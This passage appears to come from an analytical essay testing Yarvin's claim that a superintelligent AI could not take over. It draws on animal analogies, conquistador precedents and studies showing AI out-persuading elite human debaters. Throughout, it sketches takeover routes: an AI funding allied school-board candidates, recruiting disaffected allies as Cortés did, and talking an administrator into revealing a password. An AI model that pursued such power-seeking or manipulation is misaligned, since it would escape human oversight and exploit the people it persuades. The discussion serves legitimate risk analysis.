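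Yarvin also argues that an AI able to take over the world should be able to take over something much smaller. In another post on Gray Mirror, he imagines a brilliant first-year pupil who builds a superintelligence that shares his goals. The pupil wants to control his school's staff and curriculum, and to become class president or, better still, homecoming king, an honour that American pupils vote on. Yarvin doesn't explain why the AI would fail, and seems to expect readers to find the idea absurd.

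Winning the votes doesn't sound absurd, since a good adviser can help an unpopular candidate. Controlling the staff is harder, because a pupil has no authority over them and can't gain it by giving speeches. But the AI could earn money, perhaps by betting on prediction markets, and spend it on helping friendly candidates get onto the school board. Voters elect most American school boards, and few people vote in those elections.

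Even if the AI failed to take over the school, it might still succeed in taking over a national government. Police, courts and parents protect a school from anyone who tries to seize it, but a national government has no higher authority to call for help. The Bolsheviks took over Russia's government in 1917, but if they had occupied a single school in a stable country, the police would have thrown them out.

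Yarvin's example is persuasive mainly because the cleverest pupil is rarely the most powerful. The same is true of adults. In 2018 Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared the military test scores of Swedish men who went on to run companies. The typical head of a large company was only in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and thousands of cleverer men never ran a company. So within the human range, intelligence helps people gain power, but other things matter a great deal. Differences in intelligence between species may matter more, since no chimpanzee has gained that kind of power.

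### Cats and emus

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski uses animals to make the opposite point in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words. He says Stephen Hawking could have spent his career studying cats and still not have talked his own cat into its carrier. Einstein could have tried force, he adds, but that has nothing to do with intelligence and might still have failed. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server would have no body and would also have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

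Yet people get cats into carriers every day. A patient owner leaves food in an open carrier for a week, until the cat walks in. An owner in a hurry wraps the cat in a towel and lowers it in from above, and a vet can prescribe a sedative to mix with its food. The cat can't plan against any of this because it doesn't know what the carrier is for. Hawking could have asked somebody else to do it. His difficulty with the cat is a poor guide to an AI's difficulty with us, because an AI on a server could also ask people for help, and people, unlike cats, understand speech.

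Cegłowski adds that a much more intelligent mind might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That may be true, but we manage cats without thinking like them. Language models also learn by predicting what people will write next, which gives them far more practice at anticipating us than we get with cats.

Cats can influence people despite being much less intelligent. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues found that cats asking for food add a cry to their purr, and that people judge this purr to be more urgent than an ordinary one. A cat can therefore get its owner to feed it sooner, but the owner decides where it lives and whether it has kittens. American owners have had about four in five of their cats neutered.

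Cegłowski's other example is Australia's "Emu War" of 1932. He says, partly as a joke, that soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks lost to emus. About 20,000 emus were damaging wheat farms in Western Australia, and the army sent only a major and two soldiers with two machine guns. The birds scattered into small groups. The soldiers mounted one gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't keep up with the emus and the ride was too rough to shoot. The major later claimed 986 kills, using exactly ten bullets for each.

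People then found better methods. The government paid a bounty for dead emus, and hunters claimed it 57,034 times in six months of 1934. Australian Geographic's *Looking back* reports that about 284,700 were killed in the state between 1945 and 1960. Farmers also built fences to keep the birds out. Emus are still plentiful, but nobody was trying to exterminate the species. Settlers had already wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island in the 19th century.

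The Emu War is still a useful warning against assuming that the cleverer side will win at its first attempt. The weaker side may even find a blind spot in the cleverer one, as amateurs did against the best go programs. Rats would have been a better example for Cegłowski, because people have fought them for thousands of years with traps, poison and cats, and most cities still have many. But rats are small and good at hiding, and one female can have dozens of young in a year, while people are large, easy to find and slower to breed than emus.

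Cegłowski also mentions a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his time lying around playing *World of Warcraft*. A superintelligence might be equally unambitious. That would be a reason to think it won't try to gain power, but it wouldn't show that it would fail if it tried.

### What human control over animals shows

Defenders of the steep scale point out that people now control the fate of most large animals. Humans and their livestock make up about 96% of all mammals by weight, and wild mammals make up the rest. Chimpanzees are much stronger than we are, but their survival depends mostly on what people decide to do with their forests. Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, accept that more intelligence may not always bring more power, but they note that human intelligence put people on the Moon.

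This is good evidence that a large difference between minds can lead to a large difference in power, but weaker evidence about what a single mind could do. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a chimpanzee, and reaching the Moon took many people working together. If we owe our power mostly to culture, as Henrich thinks, one very intelligent machine among eight billion people might be in a weaker position than humanity is among chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also never had the chance to notice what people were becoming and agree to do something about it, whereas people might have that chance with a machine.

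### Would speed be enough?

A machine might not need to be cleverer than a person. One commenter on *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?* suggests that speed alone could be enough to take over the world, and suggests imagining what a "time-dilated human" could do. Cegłowski lists speed among the premises of the argument he criticises, and says computers can work tens of thousands of times faster than people.

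A mind of human quality that ran 10,000 times as fast as ours could do about 27 years of thinking every day. If you paused for ten seconds before answering its question, it would have more than a day to prepare for your answer. It could read everything you had published and rehearse the rest of the conversation. Yarvin's administrator might never hear anything beyond human understanding, but his opponent would have planned each sentence for hours.

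But the rest of the world would seem very slow to such a mind. Waiting a day for an email would feel like 27 years, and waiting a week for a delivery would feel like 190. The mind could use the time to deal with thousands of other people, but it couldn't make any of them answer sooner. Speed should therefore help most in direct contests with people, whose slowness gives the machine an advantage, and least in projects that have to wait for results.

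### Conquests by small groups

Small groups have sometimes taken control of much larger societies without being any more intelligent. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay that the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 16th century are precedents for a takeover by AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he controlled Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. His steel weapons, horses and cannon were not enough by themselves. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the city and killed several hundred of his men. When he returned to besiege it, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Smallpox had meanwhile killed much of the city's population, including the emperor.

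Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Horses and steel gave the Spaniards a great advantage that day, and they killed thousands of people without losing a man. But the empire had just been through a civil war, which began after the previous emperor died, probably in an epidemic. Many of the Incas' subjects later fought on Pizarro's side.

Disease can't be essential, though. In 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque captured the major trading port of Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, with little more than 1,000 men. The defenders had cannon too, and they weren't especially vulnerable to European diseases. The Portuguese held the port for 130 years, but they never conquered much of the land around it because their main advantage was in ships.

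Smallpox was luck, and the weapons came from centuries of other people's work. Finding allies depended more on what Cortés did. With the help of interpreters, especially an enslaved woman called Malintzin, he learned who hated the Aztecs and offered them a chance to fight the empire. He didn't need to say anything the Tlaxcalans would have found weird, because they already wanted what he offered. An AI could do the same without breaking Yarvin's rule about what listeners will accept.

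We also remember these expeditions because they succeeded, while others failed. Ferdinand Magellan attacked the Philippine island of Mactan with about 50 men in April 1521 and died on the beach. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. We can tell from the famous cases that a small group with a few advantages can take over a large society, but not how often it would work. We also can't use them to isolate the effect of intelligence, because the conquerors' advantages were not in intelligence.

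### How persuasive is AI?

Experiments on persuasion test Yarvin's claim about listeners more directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people 11.8 points further than a control group.

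Persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points with every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. At that rate, gaining ten points would take about two million times the computing power. This looks like the severely diminishing returns that Yarvin would expect, but there were ways to improve that took less computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers thought were about the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

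They also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Various kinds of training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The best prompt, which told models to use plenty of facts and evidence, raised it by 27% compared with simply asking them to be persuasive. Giving models personal information about the listener added less than one point.

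When GPT-4o was given the most persuasive prompt, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the inaccurate claims didn't seem to explain its persuasiveness, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

### Machines against champion debaters

These experiments had no human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether people were already close to the limit of persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

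| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13.9 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. So the best human speakers had not reached the limit of what listeners will accept, although Yarvin's argument seems to depend on their having reached it. But the AI beat the best group by only about four points, which is far from the mind control that he mocks.

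The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This supports the commenter who thought speed could be enough, since the AI won by supplying more material rather than by choosing its words better. The comparison may slightly favor the AI, because the researchers didn't let the debaters paste in prepared text.

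Yet this also suggests that further speed would gain little. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 14 seconds to read a debater's reply, and spends most of the conversation waiting for the next one. The same person needs over a minute to read the AI's reply. The AI already fills most of the time that human persuaders leave empty, so a model that wrote a thousand times as fast would have to wait for its reader. At least for persuasion by quantity, the listener's mind sets the limit, as Yarvin says. These experiments can't rule out that a superintelligence might still find better arguments.

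### From opinions to actions

Yarvin's administrator has to act, which is much harder than agreeing with a statement. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a chat of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for getting signatures.

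AI also did better than professionals at raising money. In the last experiment in the study with the debaters, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Fundraisers whose firm had worked for the charity for seven years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. However, signing a petition takes very little effort, giving away a few pence costs very little, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations.

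Comparisons with normal campaigning also favour AI. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, chatting with an AI raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, so the AI had much more time. An earlier study with an older model in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues also found that the prompt to use facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the gain from prompting isn't reliable across models.

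People are harder to persuade when they already have a firm opinion. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which likely Trump voters talked for about six minutes to an AI that favoured Kamala Harris. The voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. It would presumably be even harder to talk an administrator into betraying his employer.

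Most of the change in opinion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. This fading matters if the goal is to win votes next year, but not if it is to get someone to reveal a password today.

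In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An AI might likewise get more help by finding people who already want something it can offer, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala, than by trying to change anybody's mind.
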